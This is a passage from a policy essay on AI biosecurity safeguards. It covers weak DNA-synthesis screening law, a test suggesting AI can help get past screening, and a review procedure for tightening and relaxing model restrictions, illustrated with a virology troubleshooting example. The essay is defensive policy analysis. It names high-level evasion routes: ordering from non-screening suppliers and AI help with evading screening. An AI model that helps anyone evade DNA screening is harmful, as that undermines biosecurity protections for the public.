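US law on screening is still weak. A 2024 federal framework tied research funding to buying from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for its revision or replacement. In spring 2026, NTI described "the first serious bipartisan legislation" that would make screening mandatory, so a general legal duty was still only a proposal. The European Commission proposed its own rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

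Voluntary screening protects less than its coverage suggests. If suppliers with 80% of the market screen every order, a careful attacker can order from one of the others, so screening mostly stops careless attackers. It also does nothing about an attack that needs no ordered DNA. SecureBio's test of getting past the checks suggested that AI may weaken screening further. *ABC-Bench* recommends restricting AI's ability to evade screening for all users, while offering tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots.

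The strongest argument depends on the task. The critics are right about tasks where open models already match closed ones and many honest people need the help, as with much written biology. Delay is worthwhile when closed models are months ahead on work that an attacker would find hard, provided defenders get access first. Mandatory screening would be valuable in both cases, but relaxing a model's safeguards because of a law that has not yet passed would be a mistake.

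### A procedure for revising a restriction

A developer can record these judgements when it introduces each restriction. The record should name the task, the restricted level of ability, the people the restriction applies to, the best alternative at the time and the date of the next review. It should also include a comparison with the time before modern AI, to guard against a drifting baseline.

Three months is a sensible interval between reviews, because it is shorter than the four-month lag at the low end of the estimates for general ability. Most reviews would be cheap. Testers would run the same questions on any new open-weight models, check what it costs to run them, and stop there if little had changed. Some events should bring the review forward:

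- An open-weight model comes within the margin of error on the restricted task.
- The developer prepares to release a stronger model of its own.
- A specialised biology tool that does the same work becomes freely available.
- The cost of running a comparable open model falls sharply, or one begins to fit on a home computer.
- A safeguard fails, or an investigation finds serious misuse.
- A new trial with human participants changes the estimate of uplift.
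- DNA-screening rules take effect, change or lapse.

One credible warning should be enough to tighten a restriction. The warning might be a test showing that the model helps novices much more than the alternatives do, a discovery that the safeguards don't cover some way of accessing the model, or evidence that approved users are drifting into more dangerous work. The developer can tighten the restriction first and investigate afterwards, as long as it sets a date, perhaps 30 days later, by which it must justify the change or reverse it.

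Relaxing a restriction should take more evidence, because a mistake is harder to undo. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- An open model matches the restricted one on at least two tests of the task, including one with private questions, after correction for refusals.
- People of the kind the restriction is meant to stop could find, afford and use that open model.
- Experts see no important advantage in combining the two models or adding specialised tools.
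- Enough honest users want the help to make relaxing worthwhile.

Under the last condition, the most dangerous topics stay restricted even after open models catch up. The developer can relax other restrictions in stages, opening a task to verified users before the public and watching for misuse at each stage.

Suppose a developer restricts advanced help with failed virology experiments in January, when its model scores 60% on a suitable test and the best open model scores 50%. The gap has hardly changed at the April review, so the restriction stays. In May, a new open model scores 59%, which triggers an early review, but it scores only 51% on private questions of equal difficulty. The testers suspect that it was trained on the public ones, and the developer keeps the restriction. In August, another open model matches the closed one on both sets and costs less than a dollar per task. Experts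 find no added danger in using the two models together. The developer opens ordinary troubleshooting to verified users in September and to everyone in November, but still refuses to help with the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe.

The developer must also decide what happens if it misses a review. Restrictions on ordinary biology should lapse after a short grace period, because otherwise the developer can keep them for years by doing nothing. Restrictions on catastrophic topics should continue, but the developer should have to announce publicly that the review is late and set a new date. Under this rule, Anthropic would at least have had to explain why its follow-up study of Claude Opus 4 never took place.
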